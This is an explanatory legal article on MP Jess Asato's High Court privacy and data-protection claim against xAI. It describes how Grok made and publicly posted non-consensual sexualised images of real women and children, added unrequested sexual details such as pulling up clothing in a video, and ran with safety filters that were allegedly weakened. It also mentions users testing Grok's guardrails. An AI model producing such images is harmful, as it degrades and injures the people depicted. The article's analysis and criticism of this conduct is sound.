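# Who answers for images that users ask Grok to make: Jess Asato's High Court claim against xAI

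## The claim, the parties and the stage it has reached

Jess Asato, the Labour Member of Parliament for Lowestoft, is suing the artificial intelligence company xAI at the High Court in London. The case concerns sexualised images of her, and at least one video, that users of the social media platform X made in January 2026 by typing requests to Grok, the company's chatbot. She argues that xAI is liable under English privacy and data protection law because it designed and trained the system that carried out the requests. xAI denies liability, and no court has ruled on any of this. When she sued, The Next Web's *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* reported that UK courts had not yet resolved whether the maker of an image generator is liable for what its users produce.

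Asato was one of many targets. xAI launched the image feature in December 2025, and X users could soon get Grok to undress a woman in a photograph with one short request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that users made three million sexualised images in the eleven days before xAI restricted the feature to paying customers. About 23,000 of those images depicted children, according to Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* (2026).

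Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) lists several kinds of material about Asato herself: pictures of her in a bikini, pictures that put her beside extremist symbols, a caricature of her as a pregnant housewife, and a video that implied a sexual assault without showing nudity. Asato has said that much of it contained no nudity and that she objects to the lack of consent. These differences matter legally because an argument that works for the caricature may not work for the video.

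### Who is suing whom

Asato had already spent eighteen months campaigning for a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. She had also called for AI chatbots to come under the Online Safety Act, the UK statute that puts duties on online platforms. The law firm AWO represents her. Its legal director, Ravi Naik, and the solicitor Lucie Audibert speak publicly in support of the case. According to *Who answers for AI* (2026), a note by Slaughter and May, a large commercial law firm with no announced part in the case, AWO has instructed Marie Demetriou KC, a senior barrister.

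The defendant has changed its name twice in a year. Asato's court papers name X.AI LLC, as JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reported. That company merged with X in March 2025, according to Social Media Today. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. The deal put Grok, X and the rockets under one owner, as Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* explained, and the AI business became SpaceXAI. On 4 October 2026 Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, in a post that Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) covered the same day. He did so because President Trump had called for people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The lawyers who answered the claim that autumn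 therefore acted for SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Changing a company's name does not change its liabilities, and from here on "xAI" means this company under any of its names.

JURIST gives X.AI LLC as the defendant in Asato's claim, and no report names a second one. She has not sued the people who typed the requests. As far as the press reports show, she has not sued X either, although it has the same owner as xAI, the images spread there, and X received her complaints about them. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is also investigating X under the Online Safety Act over Grok's images. But a case against X would largely be about how a platform handles its users' posts. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* described this case as depending less on moderation than on whether a firm is directly responsible for what it designed its system to do.

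The case (claim number KB-2026-002373) is in the Media and Communications List of the King's Bench Division, the part of the High Court that hears most claims for civil wrongs. Judges with experience of defamation, privacy and data protection run the list. A judge would ordinarily try a case of this kind without a jury.

The choice of list follows from Asato's legal case, which is about privacy and personal data. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) carried an interview in which she compared Grok to a car that leaves the factory with a fault, where a later recall does not undo the harm. The comparison describes her grievance fairly, but she has not brought a claim for a defective product.

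### From the first images to the defence

The January dates below come from Asato's own account in her court papers, as JURIST reported them.

- 6 January 2026: Asato criticises the wave of sexualised images on X. She posts that using AI to strip women without their consent is a form of sexual assault.
- About 11 January: users begin to make such images of Asato. On 12 January she posts that she did not consent and that the abuse must stop. She says that she and others reported the content to X, that X repeatedly rejected the reports, and that the material came down only after a lawyer intervened.
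- 3 June: Asato files her claim at the High Court and announces it publicly. The documents are not yet available to outsiders.
- 28 July: her detailed case becomes public. Its central argument, as Howse (2026), in *xAI liable for enabling Grok's deepfake sexualized images, UK lawsuit argues*, summarised it, is that the design of the underlying model enabled Grok to generate the images.
- 29 October: xAI's lawyers date their written defence.
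- 19 November: Asato responds to the defence in a public statement. The fullest press account of xAI's answers appeared the next day, in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

As of July, the court had not set a hearing date. No press report up to early December 2026 gives one or mentions a further written answer from Asato's side.

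### What the court papers are

In a civil claim, one party asks a court for a remedy against another that it says has wronged it. The court cannot convict xAI, but it can order the company to pay money, declare that it broke the law, or order it to do something or stop doing something. Asato has to show that her version of the facts is more likely than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. She could not bring her claim under the Online Safety Act because, as Audibert told Computer Weekly, it gives people affected by a breach no private right of redress, so an individual who wants compensation has to find another legal basis.

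Before any trial, the two sides set out their positions in formal documents called pleadings. Asato started the case in June by filing a short claim form. The particulars of claim then set out the facts she alleges, the legal grounds she relies on and the orders she wants. In its defence, xAI must respond to each allegation by admitting it, denying it with reasons, or saying that it cannot admit or deny it and that Asato must prove it. Asato no longer has to prove any fact that xAI admits, but the rest stay in dispute. She can choose to file a reply to any new points in the defence.

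Each side states in its pleading that it believes the facts set out there are true, and a party who signs without an honest belief risks punishment for contempt of court. This statement of belief does not prove the facts. For example, Asato's lawyers allege that xAI's standing instructions to Grok (its "system prompt") placed no restrictions on adult sexual content. This allegation has drawn the most attention, and reports print the alleged wording in quotation marks, so a reader could easily take it for an established fact. It will be established in the case only if xAI admits it or a judge finds it proved.

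Asato's side has a particular difficulty because her case is about Grok's design, which xAI carried out in private. Audibert has said that her client and the legal team have "very limited information" about how Grok works. Claimants usually get such information through disclosure, a later stage at which each party must produce relevant documents, including those that hurt its own case. Here, these could include internal records of how xAI built Grok and which safeguards it considered. No report suggests that the parties have reached disclosure, and many cases never do, because the parties settle or a judge ends the claim early on a point of law.

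xAI's factual statements need the same caution as Asato's. The two sides' accounts of the removals do not obviously match, for example. In June Naik said that AWO had already secured the removal of the offending images, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026). In the defence, xAI's lawyers draw a line between images that breached the company's terms, which it removed, and others that it allowed to remain available. The two statements may simply concern different sets of pictures. But which images the case covers, and which of them are still online, will affect both the damages and any order to delete.

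### What Asato asks for and how xAI answers

Asato relies on two grounds. The first is misuse of private information, a civil wrong in English law that covers information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. The second is breach of data protection law, meaning the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. On this ground, she says that xAI was the "controller" of her personal data (the party that decided why and how to use it) both when it designed, trained and instructed Grok and when it published the images. The two grounds have different tests, so she could lose on one and win on the other. Early coverage sometimes confused the two, and ABC News wrote of misuse of private information "under the Data Protection Act".

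She wants several things from the court:

- a declaration, which is a formal statement by the court that xAI acted unlawfully;
- damages, including aggravated damages, an additional sum for cases where the defendant's conduct made the injury worse;
- compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR, which gives people a right to payment for harm from a breach of that law;
- a compliance order, which section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a court to make. As JURIST reported, xAI would have to erase all copies of the images and build in lasting technical safeguards, so that Grok could neither produce pictures of her nor learn from her data.

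Asato asked from the start for an order requiring xAI to stop all further illegality. Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026), published the day after she sued, already listed it. The July papers added the legal basis, section 167, and the detail. Several reports that month presented the order as a fresh request, which may have led some readers to think she had applied for an urgent injunction. A court can make an order under section 167 only once it is satisfied that someone has infringed the applicant's data protection rights, so Asato has to win that argument first. As of 28 October, no court had made such an order, according to Tech Times UK.

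xAI's main answers, as Claims Journal reported them, are short enough to state one by one. On privacy, its lawyers argue that reasonable viewers would see the images still available as AI-generated and implausible, so that Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, they argue among other things that the company did not determine the content of the users' prompts. They point out that xAI took down the images that broke its terms, including the video. And they say that Asato is not entitled to the order she wants.

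That first answer, as reported, covers the images that xAI chose to leave up. The company reportedly says it removed the video, which Asato's side treats as the most serious item. Removal may limit the harm, but it does not settle whether making the video was unlawful.

Asato replied in her statement of 19 November that the company "wants to have it both ways". She says xAI admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, drew on images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls, but still calls itself a neutral bystander. This is an opponent's summary of the defence, and xAI's lawyers would probably dispute the phrase "graphic details" in particular. If xAI does admit the rewriting and the publishing, the parties disagree little about what happened, and most of the dispute would be about how the law applies to it.

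### Other people who may sue

The day after filing, Asato said she hoped others would join the case, and she appealed for anyone in the UK whose image Grok had misused to come forward. More than a hundred campaigners and organisations, including the domestic abuse charities Women's Aid and Refuge, signed a joint statement of support. Keir Starmer, prime minister at the time, said he backed her completely.

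AWO also set up a takedown service in June for people whose images had been manipulated online. Audibert told Computer Weekly in July that it had since received a "substantial number" of inquiries. People said they had reported content to X and either waited a long time or got no result. In her experience, removal goes much better once lawyers are involved, though it often still takes several rounds of letters.

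It is unclear how many of these people will become claimants. AWO has given no figure, and people who ask a law firm to get a picture deleted have not necessarily decided to sue. Slaughter and May wrote in June that there were indications of similar claims "waiting in the wings", and that Asato's is believed to be the first English claim over non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Naik described it a little more modestly as "one of the first" to test liability for the design of an AI system. No report so far names a second person who has filed a claim against xAI in England.

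## How a user's request becomes a picture posted by Grok

Grok on X is several pieces of software that run one after another. A language model (software that reads and writes text) handles the user's post, an image or video model produces the picture, and the @grok account posts it as a reply. The user supplies a line of text and sometimes a photograph, and Asato's case is mostly about what happens after that.

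In January, anyone on X could see the first and last steps, the user's request and the picture Grok posted. xAI's technical documentation describes some of the steps in between, but mostly for its chat assistant and its paid service for software developers, and the bot on X may work differently. The particulars of claim contain allegations about the rest. Where Asato says that xAI admits a step, the source is her own summary of the defence.

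### The request and the source photograph

A user begins by tagging @grok in a post. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, drew on 50,000 posts in which users asked Grok for images between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 95% of the mentions of @grok were replies to other people's posts and that 83% of those asking appeared to be men. The group also collected 20,000 of Grok's images. About 6% showed public figures, a third of whom were politicians.

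Fortune (2026) reported that many users had found they could tag Grok and ask it to edit images from other people's profiles. Neither the person who had posted the photograph nor the person in it had to agree. The law firm Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI in California, says that all X users got this feature on 24 December 2025 and that paying users had had a version since about August 2024.

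If a user only names a person, the software has to find a picture. Asato says xAI admits that it "pulled images from across the internet". *Safety Instructions*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub by the user pre63 and last changed in December 2025, gives some outside support for the idea that Grok could do this. It is an unofficial copy of the text that xAI gave its Grok 4 chat assistant, and it lists the tools the assistant could use. One fetched a post on X with the posts around it, another searched for images matching a description, and a third extracted frames and subtitles from videos on X. But the image search was there to illustrate written answers, and the list does not establish that the bot on X passed what it found to an image model.

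The user picked the target and wrote the request, but xAI and X had chosen to let Grok edit strangers' photographs without asking them.

### The standing instructions

Each time a user writes to Grok, the software places xAI's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text and sends both to the language model. xAI's staff write these instructions in ordinary English, and users do not normally see them in the conversation. The instructions influence how the model responds, but it can still refuse a request they allow or carry out one they forbid.

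Asato's claim cites two phrases from Grok's instructions, "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and "assume good intent". Her lawyers say such instructions led Grok to process requests that other chatbots would refuse.

Part of this can be checked, because xAI publishes a collection of prompts on GitHub for its chat assistant and for "the `@grok` bot on X". The two phrases seem to come from different texts. Berger Montague found the first in a published file for a version of Grok 4.1. The sentence in that file begins with a condition that most press accounts leave out, so the model has no restrictions on such content unless something outside the policy section of the prompt specifies otherwise. Another instruction could therefore narrow this default. xAI may have had a narrower instruction for pictures of real people on X, although press coverage of its defence mentions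 none.

The second phrase is in the safety instructions for Grok 4. In pre63's copy, the model must assume good intent and avoid "worst-case assumptions without evidence". One example is that the word "girl" does not necessarily mean a child. The text also allows sexual fiction about adults, even with "dark or violent themes", and tells the model not to enforce any content policies beyond those listed. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* quoted the same language in January. Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher, told the outlet that Grok can struggle to judge users' intent, which makes a rule that depends on intent easy to get around.

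Under the same text, the model must refuse requests clearly intended to create or distribute child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions", and requests for help with violent crime, hacking, illegal weapons and several other things. Asato's own claim says that the instructions told the model to refuse help with criminal activity, The Next Web reported.

However, the list of forbidden activities does not include sexual images of real adults who have not consented. Berger Montague's complaint makes the same criticism of the published safety text. xAI could answer that the permission covers "fictional" content and never authorised sexual pictures of a real MP. That is a fair reading, but it helps little in practice. The model has to assume good intent and has no rule about real adults, so little prevents it from altering a photograph of one when a user asks.

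The published files are limited evidence of the instructions Grok was following in January. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, examined them in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed the remarks on a line in the system prompt, but Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the published history. The company was updating the collection by hand, so the public version could differ from the one in use. Neither quoted text is labelled as applying to image replies on X. Asato's lawyers will probably need xAI's internal records to show which instructions applied to the pictures of her.

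### Rewriting the request

People tend to type very short requests, but image models give better results from long descriptions, so developers often have a language model expand the request first. If a user asks for a man's photograph to be changed to show him in a garden, the language model might add roses, evening light and a straw hat that the user never mentioned. The image model is then instructed to draw those details too.

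xAI's developer service has worked this way. A copy of its documentation on the site Apidog explains that a chat model revises each prompt before the image model receives it, and that the developer gets the revised wording back along with the picture. WaveSpeedAI's *X Ai Grok 2 Image*, a reseller's page for one of xAI's older image models, describes the step as light revision "to improve clarity". Neither page is about the bot on X. They do show that rewriting was an ordinary part of xAI's technology, so an allegation that it happened to requests about Asato is not far-fetched.

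Asato goes further and says xAI admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". That would be consistent with xAI's answer, which Claims Journal quoted, that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", because users typed those prompts themselves. But if the software rewrote a prompt, the image model worked from a second text, which xAI's language model composed under xAI's instructions. The quoted answer does not address that second text.

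The rewriting step could also have made pictures milder. A developer can tell the language model to remove sexual content, or to stop if the request concerns a real person. xAI's instructions to the model therefore matter as much as the fact that it rewrote requests, but no published document establishes what those instructions were for the bot on X. The developer documentation suggests where evidence might be found. If the X bot also produced a revised text for every picture, and xAI kept those texts, the parties could compare what each user typed with what the image model received.

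### Generating the picture, and "spicy mode"

The image model takes the final text and the source photograph and produces a new picture. For video, the model animates the source image, using it as the starting point of the clip, according to xAI's *Image & Video Overview* documentation as of November 2026. The models described there are newer than those available in January, but their inputs and outputs are of the same kind.

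When given a sentence and a still photograph, the model has to fill in most of the video, including how people move, what their clothes do and what happens in the next few seconds. It does this using patterns in the material xAI trained it on, so the video can include content that no person or software wrote into the prompt. Berger Montague alleges that xAI did not filter its training material as other companies do. According to the complaint, OpenAI and Google remove sexual and abusive pictures before training, which makes their models less likely to produce such imagery.

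xAI also offered a setting for this kind of content. It released its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, on 4 August 2025 with a "spicy mode". This mode permits partial adult nudity and sexually suggestive material, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), while the service's rules prohibit pornography that uses real people's likenesses. Musk has described the limit in similar terms. In The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, he is quoted as saying that Grok's adult settings in the US allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". So xAI did have a rule about real people. The dispute is about whether it built anything that enforced the rule.

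An incident in the first days of Grok Imagine suggests that it had not done so reliably. According to Berger Montague's complaint, a reporter asked for images of Taylor Swift, without asking Grok to undress her, and got topless videos. Clare McGlynn, a Durham University law professor who has worked on legislation against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that month that content produced without prompting showed the misogynistic bias of much AI technology, and that platforms such as X could have prevented it but had chosen not to. The incident supports her first point reasonably well, at least for this product, since the nudity did not come from the reporter's words. However, the reporter had used spicy mode, which exists to make results more sexual, and the incident does not show which step added the nudity. It did give xAI public notice, five months before the pictures of Asato, that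 its system could add sexual content nobody had requested.

The particulars of claim also allege, as JURIST reported, that xAI restricted spicy mode to paying subscribers from around 9 January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that on 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which may or may not be the same change. Users began making images of Asato around 11 January, so if all these dates are right, whoever made them through the @grok account was a paying customer.

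### What the filters could have stopped

A developer can put automatic checks at several points. A request filter scans what the user asks for and can block it before any picture is made. An image classifier examines the finished picture and withholds it if it appears to break the rules. Berger Montague says that both checks are standard in the industry and alleges that xAI either lacked them or did not use them properly. Asato makes a slightly different allegation, that xAI had safety filters and weakened them.

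Some background makes this plausible. According to Computer Weekly, CNN reported that Musk was unhappy about "over-censoring" and asked staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's safety restrictions, and that three members of the safety team left soon afterwards. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing over his dismissal, says he complained repeatedly that the company was failing to prioritise safety. These accounts lack the details a judge would need, namely a particular filter, a date and the effect of removing it, and Kim's account is an untested allegation. Musk has said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixes the bug when "adversarial hacking" of prompts leads to something unexpected.

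Most of the requests in January were simple, so hacking does not explain most of what happened. *Grok'd*, a study by the Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit that investigates online abuse, found that more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated wording, including dozens of near-identical requests that users had copied and pasted. It concluded that moderating a few key phrases could have quickly curbed the flow. X tightened its restrictions in mid-January, but how well they worked is disputed.

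A phrase filter would have been less useful against material the system itself added, because the user's original words may contain nothing to catch if the rewriting step introduces a sexual detail. Only a check on the rewritten text or the finished picture would find that detail. The order of the steps, which xAI chose, therefore matters to the claim.

### Posting from Grok's account

Conger and colleagues described how users sent requests to the @grok account on X and the bot publicly posted the pictures. Users therefore had no chance to decide whether to publish the result, as they would after getting a file back from an ordinary image editor. The Grok app and website return images to the user in private.

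Because the bot replied in the same thread, its picture often landed directly under the post of the woman it depicted. Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that she would receive a notification for every new image. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* cited a programmer who observed that users could not delete images from Grok's account, even when they had not wanted what their request produced.

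Posting the picture is the best documented step because it happened in public. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment by an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, also describes users prompting the account and the edited pictures appearing on X. Asato says xAI admits that it published from "an account it controls". It is less clear whether X or xAI decided that replies should be public by default.

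### The video made from a television interview

The video of Asato shows how hard it can be to separate the user's contribution to a result from the system's. According to JURIST, the video, called the "Sexual Assault Video" in the particulars of claim, was "built from a TV interview she gave" and depicts a group of men assaulting her.

A user asked Grok for a video of Asato. Press accounts of the claim do not give the wording of the request, so it is unclear from them whether the user asked for the men, for the drugging that Tech Times UK describes, or for an assault at all.

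The starting material was footage or a still from the interview. The user may have attached it or replied to a post that contained it, or Grok may have found it, since at least the chat assistant had a tool for extracting frames from videos on X.

If the Grok 4 safety text applied, it instructed the language model not to help with violent crime but placed no restrictions on fictional adult content with violent themes. A model could easily treat a request for an invented scene as fiction, even though the woman in it was real.

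The claim's most specific allegation concerns the rewriting and generation steps. JURIST reported that the video included elements "such as pulling up her clothing that no user requested". If the rewritten request mentioned her clothing, the language model added that detail. If neither the original nor the rewritten request mentioned it, the video model added it while working out how the scene should move. The records that would prove the first possibility are easier to read than anything that would prove the second.

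Grok produced the video and no check stopped it, although xAI says the video breached its terms.

How much the unrequested detail helps Asato depends on what the user asked for, and that request is missing. If the user asked for something harmless, the system added the assault, and xAI would find it very hard to blame the user. If the user explicitly asked for a sexual assault, xAI can say that the clothing was a small addition to the user's idea. Asato could still object that the software should have refused, but that argument is about missing safeguards and wouldn't depend on who invented the details.

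### Three million pictures in eleven days

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) based its estimate of three million sexualised images on a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. Of the sample, 12,995 (65%) counted as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the total gives 3,002,712, or about 190 a minute according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

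The sample is large enough that the main figure has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH scaled it up from 101 images in the sample to 23,338, and sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

According to Conger and colleagues, CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That includes many bikini pictures, which is sensible for this episode because many users were asking Grok to put women in bikinis. But the definition depends only on what an image shows, so a user's edit of their own beach photograph would count too. The three million is therefore not a count of people who did not consent, of nude images, or of images that broke the law.

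Software also did much of the sorting. The cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber reported that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the person looked. A small model will make mistakes at this, especially about age, and a larger sample does not reduce the errors it makes consistently.

Two other counts help check this result. Conger and colleagues, working for The New York Times, used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Their figure is lower partly because it leaves out men and children and covers fewer days. AI Forensics, whose collection came mostly from before the peak, found people in minimal attire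 in 53% of its 20,000 images. The three studies use different definitions and dates, so we should not expect their figures to agree closely. Together they are strong evidence that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images.

CCDH's figure covers only the images Grok posted on X, not those people made in private on the app and website. It also ends on 8 January, about three days before the first pictures of Asato, so it includes none of her. The estimate is still relevant to her case because it helps to show what xAI could have known by the time users started making pictures of her. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it began, an increase that a company could hardly have missed.

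### Who made each choice

| Step | Choice | Who made it | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Picking Asato as the target and writing the words | The user | Not in dispute, but the wording is not public |
| Request | Letting users edit strangers' photographs without permission | xAI and X | Independently documented |
| Source image | Drawing on pictures from across the internet | xAI | Asato says xAI admits it; a copied prompt lists search tools for the chat assistant |
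| System prompt | Setting no default restriction on adult content, assuming good intent, and barring help with crime and child abuse material | xAI | Published texts contain the wording; their use for these images is alleged |
| Rewriting | Having a language model revise the request | xAI | Documented for the developer service; Asato says xAI admits it here |
| Rewriting | Adding graphic details to requests | xAI's software, under its instructions | Asato says xAI admits it |
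| Generation | Offering a "spicy mode" | xAI | Independently documented |
| Generation | Moving "spicy mode" behind payment around 9 January | xAI | Alleged |
| Filters | Weakening earlier safety filters | xAI | Alleged |
| Posting | Publishing results at once from @grok | xAI and X | Independently documented; Asato says xAI admits controlling the account |

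## Whether an obviously fake image can be private information

English law has no general wrong of invading privacy, so Asato relies on a narrower one, misuse of private information, which judges developed from the law on breach of confidence. The typical defendant is a newspaper that has printed something true about a person's health or sex life. The pictures of Asato show things that never happened, so xAI can argue that they revealed nothing private. Slaughter and May noted in June that nobody had yet tested this area of law on the output of generative AI.

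### The two stages of the test

The wrong took its modern form in the House of Lords' *Campbell v MGN Limited* (2004). The Mirror had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was attending Narcotics Anonymous, and it printed photographs of her in the street outside a meeting. Because she had falsely told the media that she did not take drugs, her lawyers accepted that the paper could report her addiction and that she was in treatment, but they objected to the details of the therapy and to the photographs. Law Gazette's *A model case?* reported that she won by three votes to two. Lord Hoffmann dissented but wrote that the judges agreed about the principles and differed only on a very narrow point. Several passages from his speech bear directly on Asato's claim.

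A judge first decides whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If she did, the judge weighs her right to respect for private life (Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights) against freedom of expression (Article 10), and neither right has automatic priority. Lord Nicholls warned judges to keep these stages apart. The degree of intrusion and the public interest in a story belong mainly to the second stage, and a judge who considers them earlier may confuse how bad a publication is with whether the information was private. A judge could easily make this mistake about Asato's pictures by reasoning that anything so degrading must be private.

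Four years later, the Court of Appeal's decision in *Murray v Big Pictures (UK) Ltd* (2008) gave judges more discretion at the start of the analysis. The case is also called *Murray v Express Newspapers*, after the publisher, which settled. A photographer had used a long lens to photograph J. K. Rowling's 19-month-old son as his parents pushed him along an Edinburgh street. A High Court judge threw out the claim, but the Court of Appeal let it continue because the boy had a right to privacy separate from his parents' and because "it all depends upon the circumstances". The court listed circumstances including who the claimant is, what they were doing and where, the nature and purpose of the intrusion, whether they consented, the effect on them, and how and why the publisher got the information.

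The Supreme Court approved this approach in *ZXC v Bloomberg* (2022), where it held that a businessman under criminal investigation could ordinarily expect that fact to stay private until he was charged. *How misuse of private information can protect the targets* (Moosavian, 2026) explains that, under the same judgment, people will usually have a reasonable expectation of privacy about their naked bodies and intimate relationships, and the law can protect information about them whether it is true or false. Moosavian, a law academic at the University of Leeds who has written a book chapter on deepfakes, thinks that Asato's claim can succeed with "modest adjustments" to the existing test.

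When English judges weigh privacy against freedom of expression, they also use a list of factors from the European Court of Human Rights in *Axel Springer v Germany* (2012), a case about press reports of a television actor's arrest. The factors include whether the publication contributed to a debate of general interest, how well known the person was and how that person had behaved towards the media.

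### How far xAI's argument could go

xAI's answer on privacy, as Claims Journal quoted it, is that "reasonable and sensible persons" would understand the images still online to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". There is a good deal in English law to support it.

A claim for misuse of private information over an image concerns the information the image conveys. Naomi Campbell's complaint, as Lord Nicholls put it, was that "the information conveyed by the photographs was private information", not that someone had photographed her. A fake picture of Asato in a bikini does not show what she looks like in one, because the model invented the body. A viewer who understands that learns nothing new about her.

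Asato told the Associated Press (2026) that nobody would be able to walk up to her in the street, strip her and put her in a bikini. That is true, but xAI could answer that she is describing an attack on her dignity, which is a different kind of injury from the exposure of private information. In *Campbell*, Lord Nicholls gave strip-searching as an example of invading privacy without publishing any information, and he left open how far English law protected people against such invasions. The House of Lords had refused to create a general wrong of invading privacy the year before, in *Wainwright v Home Office*, a case brought by a mother and son whom prison officers had strip-searched.

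Lord Hoffmann said that the lack of Campbell's consent was not enough to make taking her picture a wrongful invasion of privacy, because people who go out in public have to accept that others may photograph them.

xAI's best authority may be a European one. In 1998 an artists' association in Vienna exhibited a painting by Otto Mühl that showed public figures naked and having sex. Mühl had painted the bodies and added heads from newspaper photographs. One of the politicians persuaded an Austrian court to ban its display. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights decided by four votes to three that the ban breached the association's freedom of expression. The majority thought that the painting could hardly be about the details of the politician's private life. They saw it as a caricature that concerned his public standing.

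Together, these points make a respectable defence. If a picture that nobody believes can be private information, a newspaper cartoonist who draws a minister without trousers might be sued. xAI could say it would be safer to limit the wrong to pictures that reveal something or appear to.

### False information and obvious fiction

Asato's solicitor, Lucie Audibert, expects the dispute to be about whether a deepfake is an image of the victim at all. She told Computer Weekly that "when an image is made to look exactly like you", and its whole purpose is to degrade or harm you, it is a misuse of your private information. The purpose of an intrusion is one of the factors on the *Murray* list, which supports that part of her argument. It is harder to show that a likeness with an invented body counts as information about the person.

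The main authority on false information is *McKennitt v Ash* (2006). The Canadian folk singer Loreena McKennitt sued a former friend who had written a book about her. The friend argued that McKennitt could not claim privacy for passages that she said were untrue. The Court of Appeal disagreed. *Grok around and find out* (Peykova, 2026) quotes the court's statement that the question is "whether the information is private, not whether it is true or false". Peykova, a barrister, concludes that a picture does not have to be real to support a claim, but describes the law on deepfakes as "still not fully settled".

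The rule in *McKennitt* spares a claimant from having to say in court which parts of a story are true, which would reveal the very things she wants to protect. That reason has little force here, because Asato reveals nothing by saying that the pictures are fake. The friend's book in *McKennitt* was also presented as an account of real events. The case therefore prevents xAI from winning just because the pictures are false, but it does not decide what happens when everyone knows they are false.

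*P v Quigley* (2008) comes closer. The defendant planned to publish a novella online in which thinly disguised versions of a real couple took part in what the judge called "unsavoury" sexual practices, and the court granted an injunction although the work was fiction. Moosavian argues that it would be illogical to protect people against a sexual story about them but not against a sexual video, which is usually more intrusive and more likely to deceive. This seems right to me, but a thinly disguised novel can work as gossip, because readers who recognise the couple may suspect that the author knows something about them. Someone who watches another user ask Grok for a picture has much less reason to suspect that the user knows anything.

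xAI's three adjectives also need separating. "AI-generated" was obvious to anyone who saw a picture in a reply from @grok, but less obvious to someone who later saw a copy elsewhere. "Fictitious" is no defence by itself after *McKennitt*. That leaves "implausible", which describes some of the images far better than others. A photorealistic picture of a woman in swimwear is not implausible, even if the viewer happens to know that software made it.

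xAI may have a further difficulty with its "reasonable and sensible persons". In *ZXC*, Bloomberg argued that sensible readers know a suspect is innocent until proved guilty, so that reporting an investigation should not do much harm. The Supreme Court was not persuaded. Defamation law uses an imaginary reasonable reader to settle what words mean, but how people react to private information about someone is a question of fact. If a judge applies the same reasoning here, the comments that real users left under the pictures could be better evidence than xAI's account of what a sensible viewer would think.

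### What a realistic picture adds

Judges have long worried more about photographs than about words. In *Douglas v Hello!* (2005), the actors Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones sued a magazine over pictures a photographer had secretly taken at their wedding. They had sold the rights to their official photographs to a rival magazine. The Court of Appeal applied the reasonable expectation test from *Campbell*, according to a talk from the barristers' chambers 5RB (2005), and the couple won. The judges reasoned that a photograph, unlike a description, makes the viewer a spectator and sometimes a voyeur, and that it can intrude again each time someone new looks at it.

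Lord Hoffmann had called a photograph "in principle information no different from any other" in *Campbell*, though often more vivid. Later judges have leaned towards *Douglas* instead. Carter-Ruck's *Case Law*, a law firm's note on a more recent privacy trial, cites the Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling in *Stoute v News Group* that photographs "require special consideration" because they are particularly open to voyeuristic misuse.

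*Douglas* helps Asato only partly, because those photographs let strangers watch a real wedding, while Grok's images show something that never took place. The judges' concern about voyeurs still applies, since a person who asks software to undress a woman wants to look at her undressed, even knowing that the body is invented. The case also helps her because Douglas and Zeta-Jones could object to pictures they had not approved, even though they had sold others of the same event. Similarly, an MP who appears on television and posts photographs of herself has not agreed to every other picture that someone might make from them.

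### Control over one's own face

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than English judges. In *Reklos v Greece* (2009), a photographer at a private clinic took pictures of a newborn baby without asking the parents, and the clinic refused to hand over the negatives. The court found a breach of Article 8, even though nobody had published the pictures and they revealed nothing embarrassing. It described a person's image as one of the chief attributes of their personality, and said protecting it "presupposes the right to control the use of that image".

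This would help Asato a great deal. If the wrong is using her face without permission, it does not matter whether the picture revealed anything, and most of xAI's argument no longer applies.

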